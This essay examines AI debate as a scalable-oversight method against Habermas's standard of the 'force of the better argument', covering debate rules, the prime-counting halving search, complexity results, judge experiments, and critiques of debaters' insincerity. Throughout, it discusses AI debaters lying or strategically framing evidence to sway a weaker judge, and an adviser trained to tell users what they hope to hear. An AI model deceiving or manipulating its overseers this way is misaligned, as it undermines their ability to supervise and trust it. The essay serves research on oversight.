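# AI debate before a human judge and Habermas's "force of the better argument"

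## Habermas's standard of argument and how AI debate works

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which debater is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) worked on an older problem, how people can settle disputes by reasons alone, and held that the "unforced force of the better argument" ought to decide them. One interpretation of AI debate, the restoration reading, combines the two ideas and holds that when equally strong systems argue against each other, a weaker judge regains the benefits of a discussion between equals. This reading is a later interpretation of both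 bodies of work, and the designers of debate did not derive their method from Habermas.

Suppose a woman asks an AI system about a crack in the wall she shares with her neighbour. The system has her photographs and the survey records for the street, and it knows far more about structural engineering than she does. It answers that the crack comes from old settlement, that the wall is safe and that she need not tell the neighbour. When she asks about a damp patch beside the crack, it replies fluently. Every step sounds right to her, but it would sound just as right if the system's training had rewarded it for telling homeowners what they hope to hear. She can tell that the argument is skilful, but she can't tell from the conversation alone whether it is good.

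### The unforced force of the better argument

Habermas's account starts from ordinary speech. Someone who speaks in earnest raises what he called validity claims, which the hearer may accept or reject and the speaker undertakes to back with reasons if asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists three: claims to truth, rightness and sincerity. The advice about the wall raises all three, and the woman could reject any of them. The statement that the wall is safe is a claim to truth, about how the world is. The statement that she may keep quiet about the crack is a claim to rightness, about what neighbours owe each other. The system also presents the advice as its honest assessment, which is a claim to sincerity.

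Communicative action is speech that aims at an understanding the hearer can freely accept or reject. Strategic action aims at getting a result out of other people, whether or not they are given good reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* illustrates the difference with a snowed-in country road. Neighbours who talk it over, find that they all want the road clear and agree to take turns shovelling are acting communicatively. A rich recluse who also wants the road clear, but hints to the mayor that a campaign donation depends on it, is acting strategically. Strategic action is often open and harmless, as in a market, where everyone knows that the others want a good price. It can also be hidden, when the speaker lets the hearer believe wrongly that they are both trying to reach an understanding. The homeowner has to worry about this hidden kind. Habermas thought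 that such speech could not exist without the honest kind. Most commentators, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think his argument for that fails, though some of them defend the distinction itself on other grounds. The restoration reading needs only the distinction.

When people dispute a claim and ordinary talk cannot repair the disagreement, they may move to discourse, the exchange in which they test the claim by giving and questioning reasons on equal terms. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, described argument of this sort as a "cooperative competition for the better argument". Anyone who takes its results to be convincing, he held, has to presuppose four things about it:

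1. Everyone who could make a relevant contribution may take part.
2. All participants have an equal opportunity to contribute.
3. The participants mean what they say.
4. No coercion, external or internal, acts on them, so that only the better reasons move them to say yes or no.

If all four hold, Habermas wrote, "nothing but reasons can tip the balance". He was writing there about how moral norms are justified, but he presented the four as presuppositions of any argument, so they also apply to disputes that aren't about morality, such as one about a wall.

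In the early 1970s, Habermas came close to defining truth as whatever everyone would agree on under ideal conditions. He later gave that up and held that, on questions of fact, the world makes a statement true and even a very well justified statement may turn out false. Experiments on AI debate mostly report judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer, while Habermas's standard concerns what persuaded the judge. These can differ, because a judge can pick the correct answer for bad reasons, or follow the better of two arguments to a false conclusion because the decisive fact never came up.

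Sincerity has a peculiar place among the three claims. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that Habermas did not think argument could settle it. If a son says he cares deeply about his parents and never pays them any attention, his conduct is the evidence against him, and more talk from him will not help. In the same way the homeowner cannot establish the system's sincerity by asking it for further reasons. She would have to know how it behaves elsewhere. (Whether an AI system can be sincere at all, or be a partner in discourse, is a separate dispute.)

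Habermas first called the conditions of discourse, taken together, the "ideal speech situation". The name suggests a state of affairs that could be brought about, or a standard for judging real discussions, and for years he wrote about it in roughly that way. He came to regret the name. In the interview that Krüger, Demmerling and Habermas published as *Kommunikative Vernunft* (2016), he called it quite misleading because it turns a set of assumptions into a thing. He was fascinated by how these assumptions affect people while they argue, even when the assumptions are partly false. He compared them to voters' assumption that every vote counts. People would not vote at all without it, and if events keep contradicting it, they stay at home or turn to populists.

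The four presuppositions describe what arguers take for granted, and nobody can certify that a real discussion has met them. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Habermas's later view is that people may treat an outcome as reasonable if scrutiny of the process reveals no obvious exclusion, suppressed argument, manipulation or self-deception. A proponent of the restoration reading would therefore misread Habermas by claiming that AI debate builds the ideal speech situation, but could make the more modest claim that a judge who has heard two opposed debaters may have fewer grounds for suspicion than one who has heard a single adviser.

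### How a more capable speaker strains the standard

Habermas asked for equal opportunity to speak, not equal knowledge or talent, so a patient can argue with a doctor without either breaking a rule. The rules of discourse he borrowed from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy let anyone who can speak and act take part and question any assertion. The homeowner has both rights, but they may not help her much because of cognitive asymmetry, a gap between speaker and hearer in information, reasoning ability or persuasive skill. Habermas did not divide the gap into these parts, and matching them to his presuppositions is part of the restoration reading.

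A gap in information strains the first presupposition, that everyone with something relevant to contribute can take part. Everyone is included so that the relevant facts come out. If only the system has read the survey records, and one of them reports subsidence two doors down, nobody else can mention that record. The result is much the same as if someone who would have mentioned it had been barred from the conversation. The gap also strains sincerity, because a speaker who alone holds the evidence can mislead by selecting from it, without saying anything false.

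Access to information does not make up for differences in reasoning ability. Even with every record, the homeowner may still fail to see that the damp patch and the shape of the crack together point to a moving foundation. More documents would not help, and might make things worse. She can speak as often as she likes, but the objection that matters never occurs to her, and if someone else raised it, she might not be able to follow the answer. Her opportunity to contribute is therefore only formally equal.

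Persuasive skill bears on the fourth presupposition. A confident tone or a well-chosen anecdote can win agreement that the reasons do not justify. Calling this coercion stretches the word, and Habermas's mention of "internal" coercion does not settle where eloquence becomes pressure. The other half of his condition is clearer. Reasons alone should motivate the answer, and a speaker can violate that requirement without threatening anyone. A speaker who uses persuasive technique to hide their intentions also breaches sincerity. Skill is not itself a breach, since an eloquent speaker may use it to make a good reason clear.

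The three gaps often occur together, and a system that reasons better than its user will usually know more as well. But one gap can exist without the others, as when a barrister knows less chemistry than the expert witness and still wins over the jury. If an experiment creates a gap in information and shows that debate helps a judge overcome it, the result is therefore weak evidence that debate would help with a gap in reasoning or persuasion.

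### The debate game

In the simplest version, which Irving and colleagues set out in 2018, the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. A suitable instruction would be to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of the verdict.

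"AI safety via debate" uses a running example about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind.

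In this original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either of them to defend a false answer. Most experimenters instead take a question with one correct and one incorrect answer and assign a debater to each. This guarantees that the debaters disagree and lets the experimenters measure how often the judge picks the correct answer.

Studies differ in whether the debaters write in turn or at the same time, without seeing each other's current statement, and in whether the judge can ask questions. The scoring can also be finer than a win or a loss. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges gave a probability for each answer and chose when to stop. A judge who put probability *p* on the correct answer, after asking *t* times for another round, scored log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*. For example,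 a judge who put 80% on the correct answer after two extra rounds would score about −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting their true beliefs, and the small deduction for each round discourages unnecessary ones. Each debater scored the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to its side, so in this example the debater with the correct answer would get −0.32 and its opponent −2.32.

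The purpose of AI debate is to train AI systems. In the common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. If they cannot, Michael and colleagues point out, the training will produce models that merely sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the general problem, called *scalable oversight*, as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. Debate is one proposed solution. It uses the judge's verdict as the reward, in the hope that opponents will usually be able to expose a debater who lies.

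Because debate is a training method, whatever it restores goes to the judge, who need not be the person who later uses the system. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the game can stop at the second step, where the system gives its answer. They also expect human time to be too expensive for every training debate, and suggest training a model to predict the human verdicts and letting it judge most of them. The homeowner asking about her wall might then use a system trained through thousands of debates without hearing any of them.

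Habermas plays no part in the designers' own justification. They drew on computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. Replace the human judge with *H*, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. If *H* answers a question *q* directly, it can handle the class of problems called P. If one adviser may supply an argument *x* for *H* to check, the question becomes whether some *x* exists such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts, and the class grows to NP. Add an opponent and the condition becomes

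∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

or in words: there is an argument *x* that *H* still accepts whatever reply *y* the opponent makes. Each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists believe PSPACE to be much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy only, and a person is not an algorithm that checks each step without error.

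The rest of the designers' case came from machine learning. Programs had reached superhuman strength at Go and chess through self-play, training against copies of themselves, and the designers hoped that debaters could improve in the same way. They also looked to the courtroom, where experts explain technical matters to jurors who lack the knowledge, and thought that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. In this framing, equality between the debaters is a feature of a training game. The restoration reading adds the idea that this equality might also give the judge something like equal standing.

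### What experimenters compare debate with

Most experiments record the verdicts on debates between existing models, or between people, without training the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is one of the exceptions, with debaters that learn from the outcome. Both kinds of experiment need a judge weaker than the debaters and an independent way of knowing the correct answer. A design called sandwiching meets both needs. People with less expertise use an AI model to try to match the performance of people with more expertise, whose answers serve as the check.

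The easiest way to make a judge weaker is to withhold information. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their proposed experiments replace "thinks better" with "knows more". In the one they ran, two game-playing programs saw a whole image of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels picked at random, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. The result shows that having opponents choose the evidence can help a judge who lacks it. The experiment did not test the effect of rhetoric, because rhetoric cannot sway a classifier that sees only pixels.

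Later experiments with language used the same device, hiding a text from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and acknowledged that future models may surpass their supervisors in ways other than knowledge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hid nothing from the judges. They used one strong model for both debaters, recruited human judges without expertise in the subject, and relied on the overall difference in capability, including persuasion. Their design comes closer to the homeowner's position, but it cannot separate the three gaps. They also acknowledge that benchmark scores, which they used to compare the models, are a limited measure of capability.

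Judge accuracy after a debate is hard to interpret alone, so experimenters compare it with accuracy under other conditions. The lower baseline is a judge who sees only the question and the candidate answers, which shows how much the judge already knew or could guess. Carro and colleagues measure this instead by asking each judge for an answer before the debate and again after it. The upper baseline is an expert judge with full access to the material, whose accuracy indicates how well anyone could be expected to do. Khan and colleagues did not run this condition with their own human judges, but used the 89% accuracy that the question set's creators had reported for people who could read the text.

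Consultancy lies between these: a single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues introduced it to isolate the effect of having an opponent. They randomly assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. They also gave it twice a debater's allowance of words and quotations, so that the judge saw as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the judge knows only that the consultant is as likely to be arguing for the wrong answer as for the right one.

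Consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant must defend a falsehood half the time, and some of debate's lead over it may come from that rule. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats open consultancy, in which the adviser picks the answer it will defend, as the cleaner comparison. The adviser still faces no critic, but nobody has ordered it to mislead. The homeowner's adviser fits this description, since it chose its own answer about the wall. For her, the useful comparison is between a debate and an adviser that is probably right but occasionally wrong in ways she can't detect.

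## The case that debate restores equality between speakers

Suppose the homeowner's adviser faces a second AI system that is equally capable, has the same photographs and survey records, and is rewarded for persuading her that the wall is unsafe. The second system asks why the first left out the report of subsidence two doors down. The homeowner was entitled to ask this herself, but she didn't know the report existed. The first system now has to answer in front of an opponent that will notice an evasion she would have missed.

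The strongest version of the restoration reading is that designers can make each AI system answer to an equal, even though nobody can make the judge its equal. The opposing system exercises the right to question on the judge's behalf. The judge still has to recognise the objection that matters and decide whether the reply meets it, but she no longer has to think of it herself.

A judge may need to understand very little about a subject to decide a debate about it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras invent an exchange that a judge who knows no cryptography can follow. One debater says it could reverse the "one-way" function that Bitcoin relies on, and describes its method in meaningless jargon about quantum primes. The other debater supplies a list of inputs and predicts that any program for doing this will either take more than an hour to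 run or fail on at least one of them. The first debater hands over its program, which doesn't work, and the second debater wins.

### The four presuppositions and the debate game

When OpenAI introduced debate, it wrote that a human may be able to judge which agent "has the better argument". The wording resembles Habermas's phrase, but this is not evidence that he influenced the method. Writers who apply Habermas to AI have mostly had other aims. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, used his theory of communicative action to compare how people and language models word arguments that change someone's mind, in a setting without an opponent or a judge. *Towards A Unified Theory Of Alignment* proposes training AI systems to justify their decisions as Habermas's discourse would require, but lists debate as a separate approach that depends on human judges. *The Ideal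 Speech Situation as a Tool for AI Ethical Reflection* examines whether a system could check its own sincerity and reasoning against Habermas's conditions, and does not discuss debate.

*Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, is the nearest philosophical account of debate, but it draws on a different tradition from Habermas's. It starts partly from the argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst, for whom an argument is valid if no opponent in a structured dialogue has a strategy that undermines it. Nobody seems to have published the argument that debate restores equality between speakers in this form, which is a reconstruction from Habermas's texts and the work on debate.

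Habermas's texts give this case some support. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that, for him, most arguments make their conclusions plausible without proving them, so an argument's strength depends on how well it accounts for the relevant information and possible objections. People can therefore treat an argument as strong only if they presume it has survived a severe enough critical discussion, which he called a "ritualized competition for the better arguments". AI debate is a ritualized competition, but Habermas added that the severity of the test depends on the four presuppositions, which debate satisfies unevenly. The marks below are part of the reconstruction, and neither Habermas nor the designers of debate made this comparison.

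| Presupposition | Feature of AI debate | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a relevant contribution may take part | Either debater can raise any fact or objection it knows of, but nobody else can join | Partly met |
| All have an equal opportunity to contribute | The debaters have the same number of turns and similar ability; the judge can ask questions only in some versions | Met between the debaters |
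| Participants mean what they say | The reward follows the verdict, whatever the debater believes | Not met |
| No coercion acts on anyone, and only reasons move them | An opponent can expose a trick or a misleading claim, but framing can still sway the judge | Partly met |

Equality between the debaters is the easiest kind to arrange. Irving and colleagues say that debate relies on approximately matched debaters, because a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. They propose using the same model for both sides. Speaking first or second might still give an advantage, so they suggest having the debaters write at the same time or holding two debates with the order swapped. They also consider letting each debater inspect the other's internal computations from earlier turns, which no human discussion allows. They think this would make intentional lies trivial to discover,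 though not necessarily to refute.

Using copies also makes the first presupposition harder to satisfy. Habermas wants everyone included because different people notice different things, and two copies of a model are likely to overlook the same things. If neither copy knows that the neighbour removed a supporting beam last year, neither will bring it up, although the neighbour could have.

The designers tried to make debate work without sincerity. After Bowman's (2023) talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, an audience member asked why debate makes one side defend a position it may not believe, when scientists get by with peer review. Bowman replied that people can usually assume a colleague believes the claims they argue for, but should not assume this of a language model. He thought the better comparison was a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.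 This is a sensible reason to choose an adversarial procedure, but it concedes that debate does not meet the third presupposition, sincerity. The main philosophical objection to the reading is that an exchange without sincerity may not be a discourse at all.

On the fourth presupposition, Irving and colleagues suggest keeping statements short, so that a debater would need several to manipulate the judge and the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. This protects against tricks that an opponent wants to expose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that, even with this protection, a debate can end in the correct verdict, with every statement accurate, and still leave the judge with an interpretation of the evidence that one side chose strategically.

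### Why a lie should lose to an equal opponent

An opponent helps the judge only if exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say this is an empirical matter and may hold in some settings and fail in others.

In the example of the traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali, Bob answers the worry about the passport by saying that an expedited one takes two weeks. Suppose the real wait is six. The traveller can't tell that Bob's claim is false, but Alice knows what Bob knows and can point out the falsehood in one sentence. Bob must then explain away the passport office's published waiting times, and whatever he invents has to fit everything else that Alice can check. An opponent only has to find one inconsistency in a liar's story, so the liar has to keep all of it consistent.

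Two rules strengthen this advantage. A debater has to stand by its answer, so if Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii halfway through, she should lose. A debater can also win by showing that just one of the opponent's points is flawed, whereas competitive debating penalises speakers who leave any point unanswered. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument, and the traveller may never hear about Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. The designers admit that this would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they assume that trained debaters will already be using the best arguments available to them. If so, the line of argument that two strong opponents choose is evidence about all the lines they left out, just as a novice can learn something from a single game of Go between experts about positions the novice could not evaluate.

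The designers also tried the idea on people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each player may reveal one pixel in total. In their illustration, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, says the green is a blade of grass beside a dog. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each of Bob's explanations commits him to more claims about the picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues found lying "extremely difficult" once the players knew the game, but they ran no formal trial. The illustration also depends on revealing the pixel, because a judge who could never see any of the picture would have no more reason to believe Alice than Bob.

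The designers hope that, if the central claim is true, both debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, that training can find this strategy, and that it will not make the systems much less capable. None of these follows from the claim itself. Two systems might, for example, learn to be honest, lose the ability to spot lies for lack of practice, and then be vulnerable when one starts lying again.

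### Finding one false step among 1,024

A long argument seems to leave the judge no better off, since she cannot check all of it. Irving and colleagues address this with a search that halves the disputed part in every round. Their example is counting prime numbers.

How many primes are there from 1 to 1,024? A full answer requires 1,024 small decisions, one for each number, and comes to 172. Suppose Alice says 173, because she has counted 91. The search runs as follows:

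1. Alice has to give separate totals for the two halves of the range. The true totals are 97 for 1 to 512 and 75 for 513 to 1,024. These add up to 172, so to defend 173 she has to falsify one of them. She says 98 and 75.
2. Bob, who can count primes as well as she can, challenges the lower half.
3. Alice splits that half in turn. The true totals are 54 for 1 to 256 and 43 for 257 to 512, and she says 55 and 43.
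4. Bob again picks the half with the false total, and they continue in the same way. The disputed range shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 512, then 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

After ten rounds, Alice has to claim that 91 is prime. The judge notices that 7 × 13 = 91, and Bob wins. The judge has checked only one step out of 1,024, besides confirming that each pair of totals adds up. Doubling the length of the argument adds only one round, so an argument of about a million steps needs 20 rounds. An honest speaker can also use this process to defend a true claim. If Alice had said 172, Bob could have challenged any half, and she would have answered with true totals until he was disputing a fact the judge could verify.

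Bob is needed because the judge could not have told which half to challenge. He can, and the halving narrows what he knows to a claim she can check. This is as close as debate comes to letting her question a speaker as an equal would.

The example is also unusually favourable. If a sum is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong, and Bob can work out which. Irving and colleagues say the method works perfectly when considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but may not give the right result in general. The width of a crack, a damp patch and the type of soil can't simply be added together to reach a verdict on a wall. Sometimes an argument is obfuscated, meaning that nobody can find the bad step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes obfuscated arguments as a major obstacle for earlier theory, and the safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on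 debate* (2025) depends on there being none.

### The complexity result

The halving search is one instance of the theorem behind the designers' analogy: optimal debate takes a polynomial-time judge *H* from NP, the limit with a single adviser, to PSPACE. For two debaters who alternate for *n* turns, the full condition is

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

The first debater can choose an opening statement, and then an answer to each reply from the second debater, whatever it is, so that the judge accepts at the end.

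Counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ involves 2¹⁰⁰ whole numbers, far too many for anyone to list, but the halving search reaches a single one of them in 100 rounds.

A proponent of the restoration reading can find something like Habermas's first presupposition in the symbol ∀, which means "for every possible reply". A statement therefore stands only if no possible objection would defeat it. If the opponent always finds the best objection, there is no need to ask everyone else who might have had one. But only a perfect opponent always finds it, and the theorem makes the opponent perfect by allowing the debaters unlimited computing power.

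Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed new debate rules to address four weaknesses in the 2018 model. Human judgement is noisy and expensive, real debaters have limited computing power, and the model does not establish that an honest debater beats a dishonest one with more computing power. Under the new rules, for a problem that a computer can solve in *T* steps, the honest debater needs an amount of work proportional to at most *T* log *T*. In the 1,024-step case, *T* log₂ *T* is 10,240. The number of questions put to a human does not grow with *T*. The honest debater is also significantly more likely to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. For this class of problems, an honest debater therefore does not need as much computing power as the liar, so the result is stronger than the restoration reading requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not solve the problems of obfuscated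 arguments or of questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

All of these results concern a gap in computing power between the debaters and the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI systems may have an advantage less because of computing power than because they have learned facts that people have not. Searching an argument for its faulty step works when the judge can check the last step herself. If that step is a fact known only to the debaters, she needs evidence as well as a good debater on the other side. Irving and colleagues recognised this when they wrote that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed.

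### What the image experiment adds

In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. They played with four and with six pixels, and under two rules. The stricter rule required the liar to name a false digit at the start and stand by it, while the looser rule let the liar win if the classifier settled on any wrong digit.

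| Pixels revealed | Classifier's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar not committed | Honest side wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Both debaters used the same search program in every game, so equal ability alone cannot explain the difference between the last two columns. Making the liar commit to one digit added 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. Commitment leaves the honest debater a single falsehood to refute, because the liar can no longer switch to whatever digit the revealed pixels resemble. The commitment rule fits a norm of discourse that the newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls accountability, under which anyone who makes an assertion must justify it on request or give reasons for declining. The designers adopted the rule to shorten the search, whereas Habermas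 holds that argument without such a norm is not a search for truth.

Most of the liar's successes involved passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9, such as a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels containing ink. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank space where part of it should have been, but the rules didn't allow this. Excluding the better argument in this way is a small case of what Habermas's first presupposition is meant to prevent.

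The experiment provides little evidence about training or about people. The debaters were not trained. They had full access to the classifier that served as judge and tried out thousands of continuations before each move. Because they could test the judge's reactions in advance, they came close to ideal play.

### When rival parties inform a naive listener

Economists had asked a similar question about lobbyists and litigants decades earlier. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), Milgrom and Roberts examined when competition between biased informants brings out the truth. A listener who is well informed and understands the informants' motives may not need competition. If the listener lacks either advantage, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for the lack if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. AI debate meets that condition by design,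 since one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Their model includes a second condition, that the parties may withhold information but may not lie. Sanchirico (2001) emphasises this condition in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* and illustrates it with a number between one and ten. The true number is three, and a party who wants it to seem large may report any range that contains three. The listener announces that she will assume the lowest number in the range. The party then does best to report a range that starts at three, so she learns the truth from one biased source.

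A naive listener who guesses the middle of the range does worse. If she hears "three to ten", she guesses six and a half. If a second party who wants the number to seem small then reports "one to three", only three fits both reports, so she gets the right answer without thinking about anyone's motives. But if the parties may lie, the first says ten, the second says one, and she learns nothing. The result therefore supports debate where the judge can verify the evidence, as with revealed pixels or checked quotations, but gives little support where she has to take a debater's word.

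More informants are not always better, even when nobody can fake evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when informants lose something by disclosing evidence, a listener can end up worse off with an additional informant, because each has less reason to disclose when the other does. A debater with a strict word limit also loses something this way, because every fact it mentions uses up space.

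Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, asked what an uninformed judge could achieve only by setting the rules. Their example is a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Two biased economists each have to submit four historical cases, which the politician can verify. Suppose that 32 cases support one side and eight support the other. Both economists can find four, so the politician learns nothing from the fact that they did. But the politician could publish a random ranking of all possible sets of four cases beforehand and declare the higher-ranked submission the winner. The economist with 32 cases has 35,960 sets to choose from and the other has 70, so the better-supported side wins about 99.8% of the time.

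This is awkward support for the restoration reading, because the judge is nearly always right even though nobody has persuaded her of anything. A place in a random ranking is not a reason. Opposed parties and well-chosen rules can therefore produce accurate verdicts without the force of the better argument playing any part. Proponents of the reading also need evidence that people respond to good reasons when they hear them.

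### Judging reasons that other people give

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that human reasoning evolved for argument, so that people could convince others and decide when to let others convince them. On this view, people who reason alone tend to collect support for what they already think, with little care, but are more exacting about other people's reasons. Debate would then give the human judge the task people do better, evaluating arguments, and leave producing them to the machines.

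One result they drew on comes from *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), in which Moshman and Geil gave students a well-known logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4 instead.

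Only 9% of the students who worked alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of the groups of five or six who discussed it. Groups could have done this well by deferring to a member who already had the answer, but probably too few groups had such a member. If 9% of students can solve the puzzle alone, only about four in ten groups of that size would contain at least one of them, so some groups must have reached the answer by talking.

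This supports the idea that people can recognise a good reason they would not have thought of, at least when anyone can verify the answer once it is explained. The students were also equals who could interrupt and ask for the explanation again, and none had trained to win. A judge in an AI debate often only reads, and may already have an opinion. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, and Carro and colleagues found that judges who began with less confidence benefited more from debate.

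## The objection that advocates playing to win are not in discourse

The students who solved the card puzzle in groups could change their minds without losing anything. One who had picked E and 4 could hear the case for turning over the 7 and accept it. In most AI debates, a debater cannot do this. The system defending the wall has to explain away the report of subsidence two doors down, because it would lose the verdict if it conceded the point. By Habermas's definitions, this is strategic action. A critic of the restoration reading can therefore argue that a contest between two such speakers has no benefits of discourse to pass on to the judge.

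### How debaters depart from discourse

In most experiments, the experimenter assigns the sides. The system arguing that the wall is safe got that side by random draw, not by studying the photographs and reaching that conclusion, and it would have argued just as hard that the wall was dangerous if it had drawn the other side. Its argument may still be good, but the homeowner can't treat its willingness to make the argument as evidence that the wall is safe.

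The debater's reward then depends on the verdict. Under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used, a statement increases the reward if it moves the judge's probabilities towards the debater's side, even if it is misleading. A true statement that leaves those probabilities unchanged adds nothing.

Discourse also needs speakers who could convince each other. Feteris notes in *The Rationality of Legal Discourse in Habermas's Discourse Theory* that, for Habermas, the proponent of a claim tries to convince the opponent. AI debaters address the judge instead, and under the usual rules neither would switch sides, however good the argument.

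Finally, debaters need not believe what they say. Feteris lists the rules of argument that Habermas took from Alexy, and one allows speakers to assert only what they really believe. Habermas described argument as a competition, so competition alone does not disqualify AI debate. The critic has to object to the debaters' insincerity and their rewards for winning. Another rule on the list forbids speakers to contradict themselves. If the same model plays both sides, as Irving and colleagues propose, it breaks this rule unless each copy counts as a separate speaker.

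Suppose the wall really is moving, the second system wins, and the homeowner warns her neighbour in time. The outcome is good, but it does not show that discourse took place. Heckett and Conitzer's politician also reached the right answer nearly every time, but did so by consulting a random ranking.

The designers hope that training will make honesty the winning strategy, in which case the debaters would at least behave like sincere speakers. Immanuel Kant's example of the prudent shopkeeper shows why this doesn't fully answer the critic. The shopkeeper gives correct change because a reputation for cheating is bad for trade, so his customers have no reason to expect correct change when cheating would go unnoticed. A debater that tells the truth only because its opponent would expose a lie is equally unreliable when the opponent would miss it.

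The charge is less serious than it would be against the homeowner's original adviser, because the judge knows that a debate is a contest. Defending a view one does not hold is also a familiar part of honest argument. According to Feteris, Habermas expected people in discourse to take a hypothetical attitude to the disputed claim. A student in a seminar can do this by defending an unpopular theory. But the student can drop the role and admit that the other side was right.

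### Monti's claim that language models cannot be communicative agents

The philosopher Paolo Monti, who writes about chatbots and public deliberation, not AI debate, has made a broader claim that would apply even to a debater with no incentive to win. *AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024) argued that language models take part in discourse but not in communicative action. On this view, they write original contributions that can help people understand each other, but they cannot answer for what they write. Monti compared them with animals, which in Habermas's view can take part in human interactions while the people involved carry all the responsibility. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) partly revised this position. It calls the models "linguistic machines", which produce communicative performances without being communicative agents.

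Monti's argument has two parts. The first starts from the three validity claims. A claim to truth depends on the speaker's relation to the physical world, and a language model has only texts about it. A claim to rightness depends on living among other people as a peer. A claim to sincerity depends on whether the speaker's conduct matches their inner states, and he holds that models have none. The second part is that communicative agents are free to reconsider the norms they follow when they hear reasons against them. If developers ban certain words, he writes, a chatbot cannot use them, contest the ban or revise it.

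The premise that models have no access to the world is the easiest to dispute. A system that can search survey records, run a structural calculation or read a gauge fixed across the crack can check some of its claims against something other than its training text. Monti could reply that instruments are not a lifeworld, Habermas's term for the background of shared understandings that people grow up with. That reply is strong on the question of what neighbours owe each other but weaker on whether a wall is moving.

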